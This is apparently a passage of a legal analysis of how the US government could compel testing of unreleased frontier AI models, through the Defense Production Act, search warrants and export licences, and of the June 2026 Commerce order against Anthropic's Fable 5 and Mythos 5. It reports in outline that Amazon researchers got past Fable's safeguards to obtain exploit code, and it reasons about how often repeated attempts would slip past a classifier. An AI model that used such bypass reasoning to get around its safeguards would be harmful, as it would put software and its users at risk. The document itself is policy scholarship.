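The exception for items not supplied is stronger for weights, because the leading American developers mostly sell access to their best models and keep the weights. Some of them let cloud companies run the models in their own data centres, and the government might argue that this counts as supplying the weights. The developer would say that it was renting computers and had not sold the weights to anyone.

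These exceptions are only defaults. The rule, as FEMA reproduces it, starts with "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department can tell a developer to accept the order anyway. The developer would then have to challenge the order under the statute itself, relying mainly on Baker's doubts. If officials wanted only an account to use the model, they could argue that the developer already sells answers from its models and that a newer model provides the same service. That argument might well succeed close to release, but it would not get them the weights.

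Title I may not be available in its present form for much longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, set the DPA's current expiry date of 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Congressional Research Service does not list the main Title I powers among the provisions exempt from expiry. If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though Haynes Boone argues in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that they may still be able to place new orders under some existing rated contracts.

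The House renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would rule out a routine demand for each new model, but would be less of an obstacle to a president willing to declare an emergency over AI.

### Inspecting property under section 705

Section 705 suits testing on the developer's premises better than Title I does, because it includes a power to inspect property. Baker called the section clearly written and strong. He thought the government could use it to forecast AI breakthroughs, but expected controversy once officials used it outside the traditional defence industry.

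The dispute would be about what counts as inspecting. An inspector at an engine factory can look at an engine on the test bench and read the gauges, but it is less clear whether the inspector can start the engine and run it until it breaks. Officials would say that running a model is the only useful way to inspect it, because nobody can learn what it can do by reading a trillion numbers on a disk. That is a good argument for letting officials watch the company's staff run the model, and a reasonable one for letting them type in their own questions. It is a weaker argument for letting them retrain the model or occupy the developer's computers for weeks.

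Inspectors normally examine property without taking it, so to get the weights under section 705, officials would have to treat the weights file as a record and demand a copy. Developers store weights in files, and companies routinely copy records for investigators. But people consult records for information, whereas a developer runs the weights to provide its product. Ball and Frazier's doubts about compelled disclosure of a model seem right for a demand to hand over the weights, but less convincing for a supervised test on site.

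### Search warrants and the Apple cases

A search warrant can cover almost any file, including weights, but only as part of a criminal case. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what agents may look for. Prosecutors might meet that standard if they suspected that a developer had built its model with stolen trade secrets, but they could not meet it by saying that the model might be dangerous. A warrant lets agents search for and seize things, but it does not by itself require the company's engineers to set up a test.

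Prosecutors who need a company's help turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the investigation, the burden was small, and the FBI could not record the numbers without its help.

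The government tried to extend this to Apple. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers without the phone erasing itself. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and fought the order. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else found a way into the phone. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused a similar request for Apple's help. As Rozenshtein recounts, that judge concluded that Congress had decided against granting this power and that prosecutors wanted a court to grant it instead.

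Neither magistrate's decision binds other courts, and handing over weights would take far less engineering than writing the software the government wanted from Apple. But the All Writs Act only helps to carry out an order that a court already has the power to make, so a government tester couldn't use it without a criminal investigation or some other case. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA, by contrast, directly grants the power to compel companies. He still thinks a court might balk at letting the government use even that power to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

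### Can the developer see a judge first?

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city law that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court objected that owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It said an ordinary administrative subpoena would be enough, without a warrant, as long as the owner could challenge it first. An officer who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime.

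An order to hand over weights the same day, with prison for refusing and no chance to go to court first, would therefore be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge unless there was a real emergency. The Court also allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers have no comparable history of close regulation.

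Section 705 mostly satisfies *Patel*, since the government has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Title I is riskier for a developer, because wilfully disobeying an order is a crime with the same maximum penalties as under section 705. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of existing powers, thinks a company would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. That works if the company has to give officials an account, because they can stop using it if the company wins. A company ordered to hand over weights would be safer getting the restraining order before complying, since a judge can order officials to delete a file but can't easily check that no copy survives. An order to preserve the weights until the hearing would protect the government's interest, much like the officer guarding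 the hotel register in *Patel*.

### What would the government owe?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". This rarely stops a taking that Congress has authorized, because the owner usually has to hand over the property and sue for the money. Under a rated order the government would be a buyer, and Baker notes that the DPA doesn't make a company accept a contract below fair market value. He adds that it is unclear how to work out that value in an emergency.

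If officials took a copy without a contract, the developer would first have to show that it had lost property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) would help it do so. To get permission to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data that had cost more than $23 million to produce. The agency could then consider the data when reviewing a rival's application, and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such, and that their value lies in keeping others from seeing or using them.

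But Monsanto won only in part. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, and the Court said that breaking that guarantee for data submitted in those years could be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency might use or disclose the data and submitted them anyway to get permits. On this reasoning, a developer that gives officials a red-team report in confidence probably has no claim to compensation, though it might if they passed the report to a competitor.

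Governments cannot always require companies to give up trade secrets as a condition of doing business. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking. The judges who struck it down did not all give the same reasons, but the lead opinion rejected the state's argument that the right to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a fair exchange for the recipes.

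The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land, and that letting the growers sell the rest did not count as payment. It distinguished Monsanto's permits on the ground that they covered dangerous pesticides, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack."

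A frontier model that can help with cyberattacks is closer to the pesticide in *Monsanto*. If Congress passed a law licensing such models, it could probably make confidential disclosure to an agency, perhaps even of the weights, a condition of the licence. Without such a law, the government has no permit to offer in exchange for disclosure, and the developer's position is closer to that of the tobacco companies. *Horne* may help the developer less than *Monsanto* does, because the growers in *Horne* lost their raisins, whereas a developer still has its weights after the government copies them.

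The copy would be hard to price. One approach is to estimate the cost of replacing it. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the reporting threshold that BIS proposed in 2024, would take 3 × 10^11 seconds, or about 83 million hours, on a chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the computing would cost roughly $167 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

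Courts normally base compensation on market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. This measures the owner's loss, regardless of what the government gained. If the copy stayed locked in a government laboratory, the developer could still sell access to others, and its loss might be no more than a licence fee. If the copy leaked, the developer could lose much of what the model would have earned. A judge setting compensation on the day of the taking would have to guess at the risk of a leak, with hardly any sales of comparable weights as a guide.

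The Army temporarily took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government owed its owner rent for the plant and compensation for the laundry's lost customers. A developer whose customers left because the government held a copy of its model could make a similar claim.

None of this would help the hypothetical developer keep its weights during the six weeks before release. Under *Monsanto*, a company cannot block an authorized taking if it can sue for compensation later. To stop the handover, the developer would have to show that no statute authorized it, which is also its stronger argument.

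### What developers have given by agreement

So far, governments have gained access to unreleased models by asking for it. Ball and Frazier report that Anthropic made Mythos available to the federal government after negotiations with the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and found that it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either government received the weights, and neither needed them to find fairly alarming capabilities.

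Some developers have let the government run their models on government computers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so that scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories could use it for research. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement, and its purpose was not to test the model's safety before release.

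## Can an export licence be made conditional on testing?

If a developer needs a licence to send its model abroad, the government can make the licence conditional on tests, including tests nobody has run yet (level 3). Developers seldom need such a licence at the moment. The Commerce Department's list of controlled exports has had no entry for model weights since 19 November 2026, and a developer can serve most foreign customers without moving its weights out of the United States.

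### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of goods, software and technology, and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover products with both civilian and military uses.

The Commerce Control List covers more than 3,000 items, according to Bullock and colleagues. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The entry also gives the reasons for the control, which exporters use to work out which destinations require a licence. Unlisted products can go to most countries without one. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to blacklisted buyers, or for uses such as missiles or biological weapons that the exporter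 knows of or has reason to suspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also immediately require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter.

The regulations define "item" and "export" broadly. Software and data count as items, so copying usable weights from Virginia to a server in Brazil would be an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also treated as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

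A company that needs a licence files an application naming the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS reviews it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The review policy depends on the item and destination, and can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. The regulations give the agencies 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, not counting any delay the applicant agrees to. A developer six weeks from release might well agree to a delay, since the agencies could otherwise refuse the licence.

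The Act expressly lets the department attach conditions to a licence and demand the information it needs to run the export control system. Wilfully breaking a condition is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Both maximums are far higher than those for defying a demand under the Defense Production Act.

### The one attempt to list weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published them. The entry covered models that took 10^26 or more operations to train, the same figure BIS had proposed for its reporting rule four months earlier. It applied to exports to every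 country and to weights that companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

Many transfers were exempt from the licence requirement. The rule listed 18 close allies and trading partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and a licence exception let developers send weights there without applying. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed country could also hold weights in most other places, though not in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, if they met security standards. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* groups these standards under cybersecurity, physical security, personnel security and supply chain independence. An American developer that met these standards could have put its weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence. It would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS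 would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

All these standards concerned protecting the model's weights. BIS came closer to testing in an exemption for weaker models. A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than training a model as capable as the best open one. The AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the Energy Department were to judge capability by combined scores on widely used benchmarks. If they had found that matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, so some would have had a reason to show the government benchmark results. But such results measure general ability, and a developer could have obtained the exemption without testing whether its model helps people make pathogens.

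The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had not repealed the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later. GAO also concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

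The department had promised a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent one to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS formally repealed the original rule in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. The November rule adds controls on chips, chip-making and foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it does not replace the control on weights.

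BIS could restore the entry quickly because the Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS relied on that exemption in January 2025.

### A licence for the imagined model

Suppose BIS does restore it, and the imagined developer wants to run its new model in a data centre that a local company owns in the United Arab Emirates. The developer applies for a licence. BIS replies that it will approve the export if the developer does four things:

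- sends its existing red-team reports;
- explains in writing how it and the data centre will protect the weights;
- tests whether the model can carry out a network attack once someone has removed its safeguards;
- lets CAISI repeat that test before the weights leave the country.

These demands cover levels 1 to 4. The third would be hard to impose under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but under an export licence BIS would not have to order anything, because the developer could refuse and keep its weights in the United States.

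BIS could also set a limit on how well the model may perform at network attacks. If the model exceeded it, the developer could not export the weights but could still release the model to American customers on schedule. A refusal would therefore block one export, which is much less restrictive than halting the release (level 6). A condition requiring the developer to hand over the weights (level 5) would be hard to justify, since a government copy does nothing to protect the copy in the Emirates. Officials could use a digital fingerprint to check that the developer exported the same model it tested.

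There is a recent precedent for a testing condition, though it concerns chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain AI chips to China and Macau. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Applications qualify for this review only if, among other conditions, an independent laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States.

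The laboratory confirms that the chips have the capabilities described in the application. BIS could likewise use a test of a model's hacking ability to learn what it is being asked to license for export. But hacking ability is harder to measure than a chip's speed, because two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model, depending on the tools and time they give it. A sensible licence condition would therefore specify how to run the test as well as what to test.

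BIS could also require testing without waiting for individual applications. It could have written a testing requirement into the Diffusion Rule's licence exception, alongside the security standards. Every developer using the exception would then have had to run the tests, including those putting weights in their own data centres.

### Which tests could BIS justify?

The purpose of the Export Control Reform Act limits which tests the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for. Congress wrote the Act to restrict exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries and harm American security, and told officials to concentrate on core technologies that could pose a serious threat. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons fits that purpose well, but testing for bias in hiring decisions does not.

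BIS reasoned in 2025 that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. I think this answers most of the objection a developer might make to testing the model, even for cyberattack capability. The objection is that the risk of an export lies in the recipient, so BIS should inspect the data centre's security instead.

 How much damage a theft would do depends on what the model can do, so BIS has a good reason to find out.

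The wording of the Act also helps the government, because it lists licence conditions among the powers granted, whereas the statute in *Learning Resources* did not list tariffs. The government's case would be weaker if it used the licence for a foreign data centre to influence the American release, for example by refusing the licence unless the developer also delayed sales at home. A rule requiring every frontier model to pass a federal test before its weights could go to any foreign server might also raise a major question, though a condition on one licence probably would not.

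### Weights at home and foreign staff

The simplest way to avoid these conditions is to keep the weights in the United States. Customers abroad can still use the model remotely, and the Diffusion Rule put no new restrictions on that kind of access. The main dispute over the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic is whether the government can treat remote use as an export under other provisions.

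Keeping models and computing in the United States has disadvantages for developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2025 that American developers might need large computing clusters abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. The more a developer depends on foreign data centres, the more testing it will accept to get a licence.

If model weights were on the control list, a developer could need a licence before a foreign employee, such as an engineer on a work visa, handled them, even in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one.

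The Diffusion Rule avoided most of this problem by exempting employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed countries. A future rule could omit the exemption, which would bring developers into the licensing system even if no files left the country. But BIS would find it harder to justify requiring a pathogen test as a condition of letting an engineer work. Limits on copying files and logs of who opened them would fit the risk better.

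### Published weights

The regulations generally do not cover software or data that a company has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer therefore needs no export licence to post its weights for anyone to download, but might need one to send the same file to a single guarded data centre. This makes export controls less useful for safety, since nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them.

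BIS kept the exclusion for open-weight models in the Diffusion Rule because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of open weights, including for small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now. It also let companies train open models further without bringing them under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

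The exclusion is part of the regulations, so BIS could try to narrow it for weights, as it has for some encryption software. That would invite the free-speech objections that developers of encryption software raised in the 1990s.

### What can a court review?

Unlike the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act removes most ordinary court review. A developer could not ask a judge to strike down a testing condition as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, even if BIS had not asked a rival for the same test. *Loper Bright* would also be less helpful, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act.

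A developer can appeal within the Commerce Department and can still bring some challenges in court. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar ban on judicial review in an earlier export law, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers. A company facing prosecution can also argue that its conduct was not an export.

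Claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged the department's decision to put it on the export blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the Act did not allow blacklisting over human rights. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, and thought the company was unlikely to show this.

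A developer objecting to a cyberattack test would almost certainly fail the same way, because nothing in the Act forbids such a condition. It would have a better case against a condition that delayed its American release, since the Act is about exports. But it would still have to point to a specific prohibition, and Congress mostly limited this power by describing what it covers rather than by listing what officials may not do.

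## What did the June 2026 export order against Anthropic establish?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models off the market by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and promised to work with the government on future releases. No court ruled on whether the department had the power to issue the order. The order also covered ordinary customers, which depended on a doubtful reading of the word "export".

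### From the letter to the lifting

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own staff, use either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

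Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to keep using them. The licence requirement therefore worked as a recall (level 6) for Anthropic, though a developer that verified its customers' nationality might have kept its American business.

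On 26 June Lutnick let the companies on a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again, and allowed access for foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

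### Two accounts of the safeguards

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks considered the flaw serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused.

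Anthropic described the finding as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but others could check it because the other models were on sale. If it is right, the order denied very little to an attacker willing to use a rival's model. Officials may have worried more about what someone would find next. Fable is the same model as Mythos behind its safeguards, and Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

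Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is compatible with Kessler's statement, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. Outsiders would need CAISI's findings to judge whether this gap justified a recall.

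### What an "is informed" letter does

BIS usually restricts a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. An "is informed" letter instead takes effect immediately and binds only one company. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government does not publish the letters, though public rules often follow. The June letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

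Kessler confirmed that the order did not go through interagency review and said that none was required. The other departments that review licence applications do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, so fewer officials have to agree to impose a worldwide licence requirement than to decide a single application.

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic could not have challenged this difference in treatment as arbitrary, because the Export Control Reform Act removes that kind of court review. It could still have brought a constitutional claim, for example that officials were retaliating against it over its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which would help a retaliation claim a little, though a different department issued the order.

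### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

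The government's best reply is that people can share or resell accounts. A Chinese agency that Anthropic had blocked might borrow a Canadian's login, so a control limited to China could fail. That risk would justify identity checks in Canada, and perhaps a licence for large foreign customers. It hardly explains a ban on Anthropic's own engineers in California, whose identities the company already knows. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he meant.

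The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), suits a worldwide order better. It authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, including through notices to individual companies. A frontier model is plausibly an emerging technology, but the section covers technologies that officials have first identified through a set process. In a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency and public-notice steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The order came three days after the models' release, which was too soon for a public comment period on either model.

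Both provisions also apply only to something that export law can control. Mayer Brown considers the order the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI models.

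Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted the model weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, including some it might have needed to repair the safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for weights would not have helped Commerce, since it exempted employees of American companies and put no new limits on remote use.

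### Is answering a prompt an export?

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that people who use a model across a border get access to a capability rather than possession of the technology. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarize a contract. The model runs on a server in Virginia and she receives a page of text.

BIS had long treated similar services as outside its rules. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing power through the cloud is not subject to the regulations as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology (DeButts, 2014). In November 2014 it considered an online store whose customers used applications in the cloud without downloading them, which is close to how people use a chatbot (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final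 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, in the agency's view, a company that hosts software on an American server exports nothing to its foreign users if they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

Those opinions did not concern software that could write an attack on request, and BIS can change its interpretation. But courts give most weight to interpretations that an agency has held consistently, and BIS's consistent interpretation favours the developer.

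Foreigners inside the United States fall under a different rule, on deemed exports. If a French student in Boston sends the model a question, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to treat the answer as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. In its 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The student sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release, and concludes that, without a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users in the United States.

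Commerce could reply that a user can extract the technology through distillation, which means training a rival model on the original model's answers to a very large number of questions. It could quote Anthropic's frequent warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct from it the human-readable source code that programmers wrote.

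The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports but have no such exclusion for a model's answers. A stronger objection is that distillation takes many questions. At ten questions a day, the lawyer in Toronto would need about 274 years to ask a million. The risk of distillation might justify limiting how much any one customer can ask, or checking for coordinated accounts, but it doesn't make each reply an export of the model.

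Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. This avoids the question of whether the model has moved. If Fable gave the lawyer in Toronto the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, that text would leave the country and she would plainly receive it. A contract summary would not be controlled technology.

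Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models without identifying particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. It adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access. These are good objections to the June order, but a future letter could avoid the first by listing the prohibited kinds of output. Rozenshtein points out that the government would then have to show that the developer's filters were too weak to stop them. Tests of the safeguards would become central to the legal case, and a developer with convincing results would have a reason to hand them over.

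Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exclusion for published software. Although Anthropic had not published the weights, if giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released Fable to anyone who signed up, which looks like publication. Commerce would have to explain why access counts as a release but not as publication. It could point out that customers had no right to pass the model on.

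### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person reaching a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

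Members were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said on the floor that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The Senate sponsors likewise said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address such access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

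This supports Anthropic's side, but not decisively. Judges give little weight to what later legislators think an earlier Congress meant, and Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power officials already have. BIS's old opinions are better evidence. The bill shows how Congress could settle the matter. Under its definition, a licence requirement for foreign users of an American-hosted model would be much easier to defend, provided the model was an item under the Act.

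The bill has not become law. Supporters were still urging Congress to pass it on 25 June (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and there is no public sign of a Senate vote since.

In November 2026, BIS acted on rented chips without the bill, but indirectly, by controlling the shipment of the chips. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to sell large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the agency's old position on cloud services. BIS would have had less need for this approach if it were confident that remote use is itself an export.

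### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction.

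A customer challenging an export order normally has a difficult case, because courts require a plain violation of the statute. Legion had a better argument than most. The Act authorizes controls on exports, so if using a model remotely is not an export, Commerce exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The government would have answered that a disputed reading of "export" is not a plain violation.

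The court never had to decide the dispute because Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the order come from one side of the case. The government could also withdraw another short-lived order before a judge reaches the merits.

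### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. That lack of detail matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sends those to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government thus got a change to the product as well as information about it.

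CAISI's tests of the safeguards were less of a departure, since the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards by agreement before its release. This time, however, Anthropic could not sell the model until officials were satisfied. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing and preclearance four weeks earlier. The order also kept out foreign testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it cut off AI safety institutes outside the United States.

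According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised designated government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models (level 4). It also promised the testers staff and computing power, but did not offer the model weights.

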